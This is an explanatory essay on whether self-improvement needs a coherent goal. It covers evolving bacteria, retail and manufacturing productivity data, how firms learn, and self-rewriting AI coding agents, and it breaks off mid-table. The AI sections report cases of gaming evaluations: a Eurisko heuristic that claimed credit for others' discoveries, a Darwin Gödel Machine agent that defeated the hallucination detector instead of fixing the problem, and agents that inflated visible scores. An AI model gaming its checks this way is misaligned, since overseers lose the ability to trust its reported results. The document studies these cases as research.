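Frozen samples let researchers restart evolution from an earlier point to test whether selection can favour bacteria that are better at improving. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues took four clones from generation 500 of one population. Two had mutations that later took over (the eventual winners), and two came from lineages that later died out (the eventual losers). All four were fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have disappeared within about 350 more generations.

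To test whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each clone and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had originally coexisted. The first successful mutation helped the winners' descendants 1.8 percentage points more than the losers', but they were still about 4.5% behind. By the end, they were about 2.1% ahead on average. Some of the losers' descendants could still beat some of the winners', so the advantage was probabilistic.

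A gene called *spoT* was part of the explanation. Six of the 20 populations descended from winners had acquired mutations in it, but none of the 20 descended from losers had. When the researchers added one such mutation to a winner, it gave a large benefit, but it had no significant effect in a loser. The losers carried an early mutation in another gene, *topA*, that was useful in itself but kept the later *spoT* mutation from helping. The same kind of reversal can occur in Harris's model of programs that design their successors.

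This bears on recursive improvement because selection favoured a capacity to improve, although no bacterium could foresee its use. But at least for *spoT*, the winners had not become better at improving than their ancestor. The mutation was just as beneficial in the ancestor, so the winners had kept an opportunity that the losers had lost. The experiment is good evidence that selection can preserve the ability to improve, but much weaker evidence that selection can increase that ability. Such reversals may also be uncommon. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, initial fitness largely, though not entirely, predicted which strains did well in the long run.

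*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) did report an increase. The researchers used another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has one form that makes a mat on the surface of the liquid and another that doesn't. Each lineage had to switch from one form to the other by mutation, and then back again, with three or six days for each switch. The researchers replaced each failed lineage with a copy of a surviving one.

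Of four groups of eight lineages, one died out and two evolved mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the whole genome. In the fourth, most switches eventually came from a single gene. A seven-letter DNA sequence in that gene was prone to copying errors that added or removed repeats, turning the gene off and on. The mutation rate there rose about 10,000-fold, and failures fell from 26% to 10% per switch once lineages began using the repeats. No step required foresight, because each mutation spread by producing the form needed at the time, and some happened to make the next switch easier.

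In a further test, lineages had to switch every day with a thirtieth of the usual population. The survivors ended up with an average of eight extra copies of the sequence, and some had as many as 16. This resembles recursive improvement, since a comparable change now took less time and fewer cells. But the bacteria were alternating between two known forms, so most of the changes undid earlier ones instead of building on them. The researchers call their regime "contrived" because they enforced selection between lineages more strictly than nature usually does. They suggest that disease-causing bacteria face something similar when they repeatedly have to evade an immune system.

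Faster switching also helped to produce other improvements. When bacteria switched from the mat-forming type by means of the repeats, 21% of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of other switches. This is probably because cells that switched early had more time left to adapt in other ways. Two of the additional mutations, acquired one after the other, together raised the fitness of the mat-forming type by about 40%. The experiment did not show that these improvements made later ones any easier.

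## Data on real firms and industries

Researchers studying an industry must rely on the records that somebody chose to keep, whereas in experiments they can freeze bacteria or record every wheel a student builds. The US Census Bureau's records on retailers are very good. It surveys them every five years, and economists have linked the files to follow each shop from one census to the next. The files show which shops opened, grew, shrank or closed, and roughly how much each sold per hour of work, but not what anyone was trying to achieve.

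### Splitting up a rise in productivity

Imagine an industry of three shops. Over ten years one of them closes and a new one opens.

| Shop | Share of hours before | Sales per hour before | Share of hours after | Sales per hour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $100 | 30% | $110 |
| B | 40% | $120 | 50% | $120 |
| C | 20% | $60 | closed | closed |
| D | not yet open | not yet open | 20% | $130 |

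Average sales per hour rise from $100 to $119. The method that Foster and colleagues applied to American retailing splits the $19 into five parts:

- Within: each surviving shop's gain in productivity, multiplied by its old share. Shop A gained $10 and had 40% of the hours, which gives $4.
- Between: each surviving shop's change in share, multiplied by the gap between its old productivity and the old industry average. Shop B was $20 above the average and gained ten percentage points of share, which gives $2. A was exactly average, so its loss of share doesn't count here.
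- Cross: the change in productivity multiplied by the change in share. A gained $10 but lost ten points, which gives −$1.
- Entry: the new shop's share multiplied by its lead over the old average. For D, this is 20% of $30, or $6.
- Exit: the closed shop's share multiplied by its shortfall from the old average. For C, this is 20% of $40, or $8.

In symbols, if *s* is a shop's share, *p* its productivity and *P* the industry average, with a prime for later values,

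Δ*P* = Σ *s*Δ*p* + Σ (*p* − *P*)Δ*s* + Σ Δ*p*Δ*s* + Σ *s*′(*p*′ − *P*) − Σ *s*(*p* − *P*).

The first three sums run over surviving shops, the fourth over new ones and the last over closed ones.

The between and exit parts add up to the Price equation's selection term for the shops that existed at the start, and the within and cross parts add up to its transmission term. The entry part has no equivalent unless D is a copy of an older shop, because otherwise D has no parent. If B and D belong to the same chain, an economist could calculate the parts by firm instead of by shop. The chain's share of hours then rises from 40% to 70%, entry contributes nothing, and the between part rises from $2 to $6. The same events can therefore be counted as the arrival of a better shop or as the growth of a better firm.

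### Shops and chains

The United States had about 1.5 million shops in each census year from 1987 to 1997, and labour productivity in the sector rose by about 11% over the decade. Foster and colleagues found that the opening and closing of shops accounted for 98% of the rise. Among shops that stayed open, productivity growth within each shop contributed 16%, and the shift of labour towards shops that were already more productive contributed 24%. A further −39% offset nearly all of this, because shops whose productivity rose tended to lose share of the sector's labour.

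The turnover of shops looks a lot like trial and error. Weighted by hours, 70% of the least productive fifth of shops in 1987 had closed by 1997, compared with 39% of the most productive fifth. New shops were spread almost evenly across the productivity ranking. Many of them failed within a few years, and those that failed were much less productive than established shops. Those that survived improved faster in their first five years than established shops did.

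Chains opened more productive stores than trial and error did. New stores opened by chains and other existing firms were 11% more productive than the shops that stayed open throughout the decade had been in 1987. Compared with the same benchmark, shops opened by new firms were 7% less productive, and shops whose whole firm closed were 25% less productive. Existing firms' new stores accounted for about two thirds of the contribution that new stores made to productivity growth. Foster and colleagues, in the published version of the study, emphasize the gap between the weak single-shop firms that closed and the productive stores that large national chains opened.

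When a chain opens its fiftieth store, it copies routines it has already tried in 49 others. The new store is a product of successor selection, but someone chose to make the copy, and a manager picked the site. Managers directed only part of the process, because only about a fifth of the movement of jobs between shops, beyond what the sector's overall growth required, took place inside firms. Most of it took place between firms, where no manager was in charge of both sides.

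The split is also accounting and doesn't identify causes. When a large store opens, the shop across the road loses customers but still needs someone at the till, so its sales per hour worked fall. The new store has then lowered the within part as well as raising the entry part. A new store can also raise the within part. According to a McKinsey study cited by Foster and colleagues, pressure from Wal-Mart led other retailers to copy its technology and methods, and some of the resulting gains would appear as improvement within existing shops.

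### Other industries and later decades

Factories became more productive mostly through improvements at existing plants. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) attributes 77% of the rise in US manufacturing output per hour between 1977 and 1987 to gains within surviving plants and 29% to plants opening and closing. The other components were slightly negative overall. In steel, gains within surviving plants accounted for 93%. Existing mills refitted and shed workers, and the average steelworker's plant shrank from 7,000 employees in 1980 to 4,000 in 1985.

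These percentages depend heavily on the method. When Foster and colleagues also counted machinery and materials as inputs, the within part for all manufacturing fell from 77% to 48%. For 1977 to 1982, which ended in a severe slump, the within part was negative by this measure but above 100% for output per hour. The length of the period also matters, because plants less than a year old had only about 1% of manufacturing jobs, while those less than ten years old had about 26%. The contribution of entry and exit to manufacturing growth over the full decade varied less, from 25% to 31% across all the methods they tried.

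The timing of a study could also mislead in another way. *Chaos Before Order* (Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues, 2022) builds on the hypothesis that an innovation first brings a rush of start-ups and experiments, which widens the gap between good and bad producers and may slow an industry's growth. Under this hypothesis, faster growth comes only after a shakeout. If that is right, a study that ended before the shakeout would find plenty of variation but hardly any improvement.

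The sources of productivity growth in retailing changed after the 1990s. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024) followed the sector to 2017 in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*. Stores that stayed open throughout a decade contributed 20% of growth in the first decade, 42% in the second and 43% in the third. New stores contributed 53%, 44% and 18%. By the last decade, continuing stores were the largest source of growth, just ahead of closures at 39%.

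Regrouping the parts as in the Price equation gives a different result. The figures are approximate percentage points of growth over each decade.

| Decade | Selection among existing stores (between + exit) | Changes inside surviving stores (within + cross) | New stores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1997 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 18.6 |
| 1997–2007 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 31.8 |
| 2007–2017 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 12.0 |

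Selection among existing stores contributed eight or nine points in every decade. The other two columns, where managers had the most influence, varied widely. In the best decade, existing firms opened most of the new stores that raised productivity, and national chains' surviving stores became 26% more productive. Smith and colleagues suggest that the chains were consolidating what they had learned. Selection without an overall aim could therefore explain steady growth in this sector, but probably not its fastest growth. The columns are approximate because errors in the recorded hours can shift growth from one to another.

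Governments can also change which variants succeed. Haskel and Sadun (2009), in *Entry, Exit and Labor Productivity in U.K. Retailing*, describe how big British retailers turned to smaller shops after stricter planning rules made large ones harder to open, and suggest that this may have contributed to a slowdown in productivity. In 2003, the 171 firms with more than 100 shops employed 57% of Britain's retail workers, so a rule that changed a few firms' plans could redirect much of the industry.

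### Profit is a rough test of productivity

Shops and factories close when they lose money, which can happen even if they are efficient. Two concrete plants might have the same number of workers. The first produces 12 tonnes per hour of work and sells them at $10 each, for $120. The second produces only 10 tonnes but has no competitor nearby, so it can charge $13 and take in $130. If wages and materials cost each plant $125 per hour of work, the first one closes. If each plant had used half of the industry's hours, average output would fall from 11 tonnes per hour to 10.

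Most business records would not show this, because they contain sales in dollars and not the quantity of goods. By that measure, the second plant is more productive and the industry has improved. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) examined industries with separate data on each producer's prices and quantities. Producers with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while those with higher sales per unit of input tended to charge higher ones. Earlier studies had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and understated both.

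The two measures still overlap a good deal. In a simple model Foster and colleagues calibrated to resemble American shops, profit had a correlation of 0.9 with measured productivity and 0.7 with actual productivity (1 would mean they moved together perfectly). Selection by profit therefore tends to favour efficient producers, but it also favours those with a good location or a lack of rivals.

### Practice and forgetting

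Much of the improvement inside a firm comes from doing the same thing many times. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations change their routines, trace the idea to studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and the Second World War. The labour cost of an airframe fell as the total number built rose, roughly according to

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*^(−*a*),

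where *C*₁ is the cost of the first airframe, *C*ₙ the cost of the *n*th, and *a* a constant that sets the speed of learning.

If *a* is 0.322, every doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20%. If the first airframe takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The hundredth takes about 22,700 hours and the thousandth about 10,800. Similar curves fit many products, firms and countries, although the speed of learning varies widely. Most studies found that the firm's total past output mattered more than the experience of individual workers, so a large part of the learning must lie in routines, tools and the organization of work.

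A learning curve describes ordinary improvement, not recursive improvement. To cut the cost of an airframe by another 20%, the factory has to double the total number it has ever built, so each cut takes more work than the last. The cost can still fall by a steady 20% a year if that total doubles every year, but this requires the factory to build twice as many airframes each year as the year before.

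Gains also have to last, and in firms they often don't. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* finds that data from a commercial aircraft maker contradict the simple learning curve, in which costs can only fall as total output rises. The data strongly support a model in which experience lowers costs but fades over time.

Suppose a factory keeps 60% of its experience from one year to the next and builds 40 planes a year. Its stock of experience settles at 100 planes, where it loses 40 planes' worth each year and gains 40. If orders drop to 10 a year, the stock sinks towards 25. Experience has then halved twice, so with the same learning curve each plane eventually needs 56% more work than before, even though the factory has built more planes in total. This can happen without anyone making a bad decision, because the factory keeps its gains only while it keeps building planes, which depends on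 orders.

### Goals taken one at a time

Even a single firm may lack a coherent goal. Richard Cyert and James March, two of the Carnegie researchers whose observations of companies inspired Winter, described firms in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) as coalitions of people who want different things. Sales wants full warehouses so that customers never wait, while finance wants less money tied up in stock. In their account, departments pursue their own goals, the firm accepts any result that is good enough on each, and managers deal with whichever goal is causing trouble at the moment. They argued that firms rarely settle conflicts between goals by working out how much each one is worth.

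A firm that behaves like this can lose money in a way very close to a money pump, even without a trader to exploit it. It might raise its stock from four weeks' worth to eight after customers complain, then cut it back to four after a bad quarter. If each change costs $50,000 in overtime and discounts, the firm has spent $100,000 to return to where it started.

How quickly the waste would hurt a firm against its competitors depends on how much they differ in other ways, and they differ a lot. The retail data in Foster and colleagues imply that a shop at the 75th percentile of its industry sells about 77% more per hour than one at the 25th. A firm with $10 million in sales that wastes $100,000 a year loses 1% of its revenue, which is small compared with that gap. It can stay inconsistent for a long time and still improve. If its managers discover a better way of forecasting demand during one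 of the swings, five weeks of stock may serve customers as well as eight used to. The pressure that coherence arguments describe exists here, but larger differences between firms can easily outweigh it.

The lack of an agreed ranking also affects what a firm learns. Levitt and March point out that departments with different targets judge the same result differently, and that new leaders tend to think worse of past results than their predecessors did. A firm may therefore drop a routine that works as well as ever because the people judging it have changed.

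### Learning the wrong lesson

Firms keep routines that seem to succeed, but the routines may have little to do with the success. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel sure they have learned something but have misjudged which actions led to which results. In a boom, almost every routine meets its target, so a firm becomes more attached to whatever routines it happened to be using. In a slump, nothing works, and the firm may abandon good routines along with bad ones.

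Moving targets can have the same effect. If a firm resets its target every year to match its latest results, it will land just above or just below the target more or less by chance. If every firm aims for the industry average, some will stay above it and others below it for years. Promotion makes this worse, because people who have risen through a run of good results tend to overestimate their control over risks. In the Price equation's terms, managers choose routines by a trait that barely covaries with capability.

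Correct feedback can mislead too. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes the first time a team does it by an old procedure, and each doubling of experience cuts the time by 20%. After 64 attempts, it takes 26 minutes. A new procedure takes 60 minutes the first time and improves at the same rate. A team that tries it once will compare 60 minutes with 26 and go back to the old one. The team would have needed 14 attempts at the new procedure to beat 26 minutes, and by the 64th attempt it would have taken them 16.

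Levitt and March call this a competency trap. People are less likely to fall into it when the new procedure is far better from the start or when they learn it quickly, and more likely to when they choose between procedures quickly, because they then drop the new one before practising it enough. Their examples include the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine, which they think may have lasted because people had so much experience with them.

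A coherent goal would not free the team from this trap. Everyone in the example wants to finish the task faster, and each choice is consistent with that. The team lacks a forecast of how quickly it would improve, or a willingness to accept worse results for a while. Superstitious learning is similar, since a manager with perfectly consistent preferences can still misread a boom. Many of firms' failures to improve are therefore failures of knowledge and foresight, and are not evidence for or against the need for a coherent goal.

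### Good practices that did not spread

If copying and competition worked well, a profitable practice would not remain unused for decades. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) tested this in a randomized experiment on large textile firms near Mumbai. The firms' plants followed only a minority of 38 practices that had long been standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording defects, maintaining machines before they broke down and tracking stock.

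A consulting firm spent a month examining each plant. It then spent four more months helping managers introduce the practices in the treatment plants, which were chosen at random. Productivity in these plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control plants, as quality improved and stocks of materials shrank. Within three years, the firms that received the full help had also opened more plants.

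The owners wanted profits before the consultants arrived, so a lack of purpose can't explain why they hadn't adopted the practices. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was information. Some owners hadn't heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would raise profits. Competition hadn't driven badly run firms out of business, because owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with a plant, and a well-run firm could grow only as far as the family had time to manage it. Both forms of selection had failed, since weak firms stayed open and good routines weren't copied.

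When the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy. They were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. With only 17 firms in one industry, the experiment can't show how common such obstacles are. But it is unusually direct evidence that an industry of people seeking profit can leave large, well-known improvements unused until someone deliberately introduces them.

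Industries and firms thus often improve without a single guiding objective, and some firms improve even though their departments disagree about what they want. This is good evidence against the claim that every self-improvement loop needs a coherent goal, but much weaker evidence that a loop could run without any purposes. People who wanted something designed the new shops, refitted the steel mills and hired the consultants, and they all faced roughly the same test, which was to make a profit. Census records can't separate these influences, because every industry in them was run by such people.

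## AI agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers who work with software agents can save every version of a program, restart from any of them, and replace or remove the test that determines which versions survive. This is close to rerunning the history of American retailing without the profit motive, which nobody can do.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, meaning the code, tools and instructions around the model. The harness determines, for example, how the model views a file, what it sees after an error and how often it may try again. In recent experiments, self-rewriting agents have mostly changed only the harness, so the results show how much an agent can improve by making better use of the same model.

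### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. Some heuristics could modify others or create new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it helped make a valuable discovery, and Eurisko gave heuristics of high worth more chances to run. Lenat used the program to design a fleet for the war game *Traveller*, and the fleet won a national tournament in 1981. But Lenat regularly looked through the results and steered the search, and he claimed about 60% of the credit for the win.

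One heuristic in Eurisko gained a high worth without discovering anything. It looked for valuable discoveries by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of discoverers. As with deception in Harris's model, the trait succeeded because it brought in resources, and no part of Eurisko needed to have the goal of getting credit. The records that determined worth were part of the program, so the variants could change the criterion used to evaluate them. Designers of later systems have mostly tried to prevent this.

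### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. One round of their loop goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A fixed diagnostic procedure reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes a feature to add.
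3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The copy takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a higher score and fewer children. In a simplified version of the rule, its chance is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three children gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 30% and has no children gets a weight of 30, so the lower-scoring agent is three times as likely to be the next parent.

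After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

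The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers always picked the highest scorer as the parent, the loop reached 39.7%, which was lower than the best agent's score. Similarly, the fittest of Lenski's early bacteria lost in the long run. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which accounts for this by measuring how well an agent's whole line of descent performs.

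The gains did not always carry over to other models. The SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers switched it and the original agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, while the original solved 19.0%. The Polyglot agent had used OpenAI's o3-mini in its tests. With the two Claude models, it scored 33.3% and 36.8%, barely above the original agent's 32.0% and 35.6%. The Polyglot results are only weak evidence that the improvements generalize, though Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results in support of that claim.

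This system changes the harness but keeps the model, the tests, the diagnostic procedure and the rule for choosing parents fixed. Loops of this kind sometimes exploit their tests, even when the criterion is kept outside the agent. In a side experiment, the team used the system to stop a model from reporting tool use that never happened. One agent earned a perfect score by defeating the method for detecting the problem, without solving it. The team saw this more often when the agents could read the code that checked them.

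### What a population can solve

Knowledge of how to solve a set of tasks can be spread across many agents, as knowledge of good practice is spread across the firms in an industry. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The View from Nowhere*, using a run of Group-Evolving Agents, an earlier method in which selected parents share their experience. The population as a whole solved 9 more of 60 SWE-bench tasks than its best member did.

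Some of that gap is probably luck, since an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time. The researchers tested the best agent from a Polyglot run of the same method five times on the same 60 tasks. It solved 92% on average but solved every task at least once, a gap of eight percentage points for a single agent. Twenty agents with one try each will show a gap for the same reason, even if all of them are equally good.

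The team's own method, Population-Centered Evolution, tries to combine the scattered successes. Before an agent modifies itself, a separate model compares how all the earlier agents handled one of the tasks and describes any pattern it finds. On one SWE-bench task, 10 of 17 attempts had ended without changing the code, so the next agent gained a check for empty answers and a limited number of repair attempts.

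With the same models and schedule, the best agents from this method solved an average of 75.0% of SWE-bench tasks over two runs, compared with 70.0% for Group-Evolving Agents. On Polyglot, they averaged 99.4% over three runs, compared with 85.6%. The gap between the population and its best member shrank from 14.2 to 10.0 points on SWE-bench, and from 14.4 to 0.6 points on Polyglot.

In each of the three Polyglot runs, the largest jump from parent to child was between 17 and 19 tasks, and that parent scored below the population's median. This suggests that the gains came mainly from better-informed changes (transmission, in the Price equation's terms), with little help from picking strong parents.

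The criterion is still an outside test, and an agent can reach the maximum score. In one Polyglot run, an agent solved all 60 tasks in the third generation. Yan and colleagues continued the run for another 17 generations, in which later agents could equal that score but not beat it. The loop could not have detected any further improvement, because no score could reflect it.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't rewrite the procedure that proposes its changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies both the task agent and itself. The model and the tests stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the method for choosing which agents to modify next. The agent therefore can't change the criterion it is judged by.

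The researchers had the agent work on two tasks at once. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated robot's performance during training. After 100 rounds, the median test score had risen from 0 to 0.71 on papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on robots. The original agent scored 0 on papers because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of that gain came from learning to do so.

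The researchers tested whether the meta agent had become better at improving things by moving it to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped it from changing itself further and gave it 50 attempts to build a better task agent. Across five runs, the best task agent it built scored a median of 0.63 higher than the one it started with. The original meta agent, given the same number of attempts, had a median gain of 0.

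The researchers then transferred the two parts of the program separately. The gain was 0.62 with only the evolved meta agent, which makes the changes, and 0.10 with only the evolved task agent. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the meta agent. Evolved hyperagents had, for example, written code to track scores across versions and kept notes on which changes had worked.

This is stronger evidence than most studies offer that an improver has itself improved, but the original meta agent was a very weak baseline. Its task agent started with a score of 0 because of the answer format, and in most runs 50 attempts did not fix even that. The advantage also shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves, loops that started with evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 after 200 rounds, while loops that started from scratch reached 0.61. The difference was not statistically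 significant, so a new loop could largely relearn whatever the evolved hyperagents had learned.

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, gave hyperagents a forecaster that predicts how a proposed change will affect each task. If the overall forecast is worse than the parent's score, the meta agent may revise the change once before the test. Every few rounds, the meta agent also rewrites the forecaster. The new version replaces the old one only if it better predicts the outcomes of later changes.

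This loop has two criteria, test scores for the agents and accuracy for the forecaster. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers measure accuracy by the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 80% gives an error of 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. In 19 of 28 comparisons on coding tasks, rewritten forecasters did better than the ones in use. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time. Comparisons within a run are not independent, so this is only modest evidence that the forecaster improved.

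The forecaster seemed to help the loop. After 40 generations, the selected agents' success rate on a separate set of coding tasks was 13.25 percentage points higher than the original agent's. The gain for ordinary hyperagents was 5.42 points. Evolution has no equivalent of a forecast made before a variant is tried. But the idea of forecasting came from the researchers, who built it in, rather than from the loop.

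### AIDE²

Most of these agents were tested on general programming, which may differ from the skills needed to improve an AI agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI tested their system, AIDE², on tasks closer to AI research, such as training models and improving other agents' harnesses.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed dollar budget to improve a piece of code, guided by scores it can see. It then submits its best solution, which the system grades on hidden data. In the outer loop, another agent proposes a rewrite of the best research agent so far, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the hidden grade goes up.

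In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, which none of the original tasks had involved.

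In the main run, Weco's human-built agent proposed every rewrite and never changed, so the agent that improved was not improving itself, despite the study's title. The researchers therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which the research agent from step 47 took over the outer loop. In three 50-step runs, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent from the same starting point. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

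At least one part of the final agent does nothing. It has a rule for avoiding solutions whose high scores might be flukes, but when the researchers replayed old runs, the rule never changed which solution the agent chose. The system evaluates each agent as a whole, so useless code can remain alongside useful code.

Selection by score did not make the agents exploit tests more. On a separate task of writing fast code for graphics chips, the researchers counted how often an agent raised the score it could see without a matching gain in actual use. This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the original agent and 32% for the final one. The hidden grading may help explain the drop, since a trick that raises only the visible score does not improve an agent's score in the outer loop.

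Even so, the agent was not fully separated from the test. One task's scoring program crashed whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was sensible, but it means an agent's code could affect its grade by changing how the scoring worked.

### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that a score can itself be an obstacle. They evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to navigate a maze. The obvious score, how close a robot ended up to the exit, rewarded robots for entering dead ends near it. Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that ended up somewhere earlier robots had not. Novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that used the score solved it in 3.

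Novelty search has no objective in the usual sense, but it does have a criterion for what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley used a robot's final position. This works in an enclosed maze because a search that keeps finding new positions must eventually reach the exit. When they removed part of the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search lost most of its advantage. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which keeps many low-scoring agents, comes from the same line of research.

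### SelfSearch

In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) used neither a score nor a measure of novelty. They started with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple initial agent and ran two lineages side by side. They told the agent in the "capability" lineage to build tools for things it couldn't yet do, and the agent in the "adaptive" lineage to get better at changing its approach when the evidence went against its plan.

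In each generation, the agent receives an editable copy of its own code and the records of the two previous editing sessions, one from each lineage. A record contains the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results, and the changes it made. The agent looks for a weakness in its code, edits the copy and checks that it works. The edited copy becomes the agent for the next generation. In symbols,

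(*B*ₖ₊₁, *e*ₖ) = SelfImprove(*B*ₖ; *E*ₖ, *d*),

where *B*ₖ is the agent in generation *k*, *E*ₖ the earlier records, *d* the lineage's instructions and *e*ₖ the new record. To supply records for the first generation, the researchers ran the initial agent once under each set of instructions, kept the records and threw away the edited code.

The agents never see benchmark tasks or results, and the researchers test only the agents produced after ten generations. Each agent has exactly one successor, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero, as it was for the students who passed on their last two wheels. Any gain has to come from the changes the agents make to their inherited code.

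The researchers ran the search once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek's V4 models, then compared the results with the initial agent on three tests. SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks.

| Test | Models | Initial agent | Capability lineage | Adaptive lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | GPT | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
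| | DeepSeek | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | GPT | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| | DeepSeek | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GPT | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| | DeepSeek | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

Ten of the twelve results are better than the initial agent's, one is the same and one is worse. The worse result is from DeepSeek's capability lineage on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the number of tasks solved fell from 41 to 40 and the cost per task fell by 38%.

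The gains are also only a few tasks each. On Terminal-Bench, the initial GPT agent solved 39 tasks. The capability agent solved 49, including 33 of those 39, so it gained 16 tasks and lost 6. If each of these 22 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this favourable would occur about 3% of the time. DeepSeek's capability agent gained 13 tasks and lost 6, for which the same calculation gives about 8%. GPT's adaptive agent gained 9 and lost 8.

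Nearly all the results point the same way, which is more convincing than any single result. But the two lineages share records, and each model family had only one search, so the twelve results are far from independent. Yang and colleagues themselves call for research into how consistently separate searches produce such gains.

The paper also compares SelfSearch with two loops that did use test scores. These loops cost more to run, and their best agents solved about as many SWE-bench tasks as the SelfSearch agents did. But each loop picked its agents by their performance on only ten tasks, so one lucky success could raise a score by ten percentage points. The comparison therefore shows that a loop can do about as well without a score as with a crude one, but not how SelfSearch would do against a loop with a good test.

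### How the agents found things to improve

Many of the changes came from problems the agents ran into while editing. In the DeepSeek search, one lineage shortened long lines in search results by keeping only the beginning and end, which could hide the text the agent was looking for. The other lineage noticed this in the record and changed the tool to show the text around each match. A generation later, the first lineage reproduced the fault and adopted the fix.

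Records like these seem to help slightly. Without access to them, the two DeepSeek lineages averaged 83.8% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 86.7%, a difference of three or four tasks. The GPT lineages averaged 74.2% instead of 76.2%, slightly below the initial agent's 75.0%.

A loop that learns only from its own editing may become specialized in editing, much as Lenski's bacteria became specialized for their flasks. From the sixth generation on, eight of the ten changes in the GPT lineages concerned tools for reading records of earlier sessions. The agents didn't use their special reader for these records on any of the 269 test tasks. It may have made later editing easier, as recursive improvement would require, but the study didn't measure this.

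The most widely used additions were much more ordinary. Within the first three generations, both GPT lineages acquired tools for replacing text within a file and for viewing selected lines, and the final agents used text replacement on more than three quarters of the tasks. Yang and colleagues note that such tools resemble designs already known to work well for coding agents. These designs may have been in the models' training data, and the models may have added them because the deliberately simple initial agent lacked them. In that case, the early progress came largely from catching up with existing practice, which a loop can do only once.

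### Whether the improver improved

The clearest way to test whether the agents get better at making improvements is to run the same loop twice, once with the original agent making all the changes and once with each new agent making the next ones. Three of the studies did this. In the table, the figures for Hyperagents are medians over five runs, and those for SelfSearch are averages of its two lineages.

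| System and test | Initial agent | Original improver throughout | Improver also changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot (50 tasks) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
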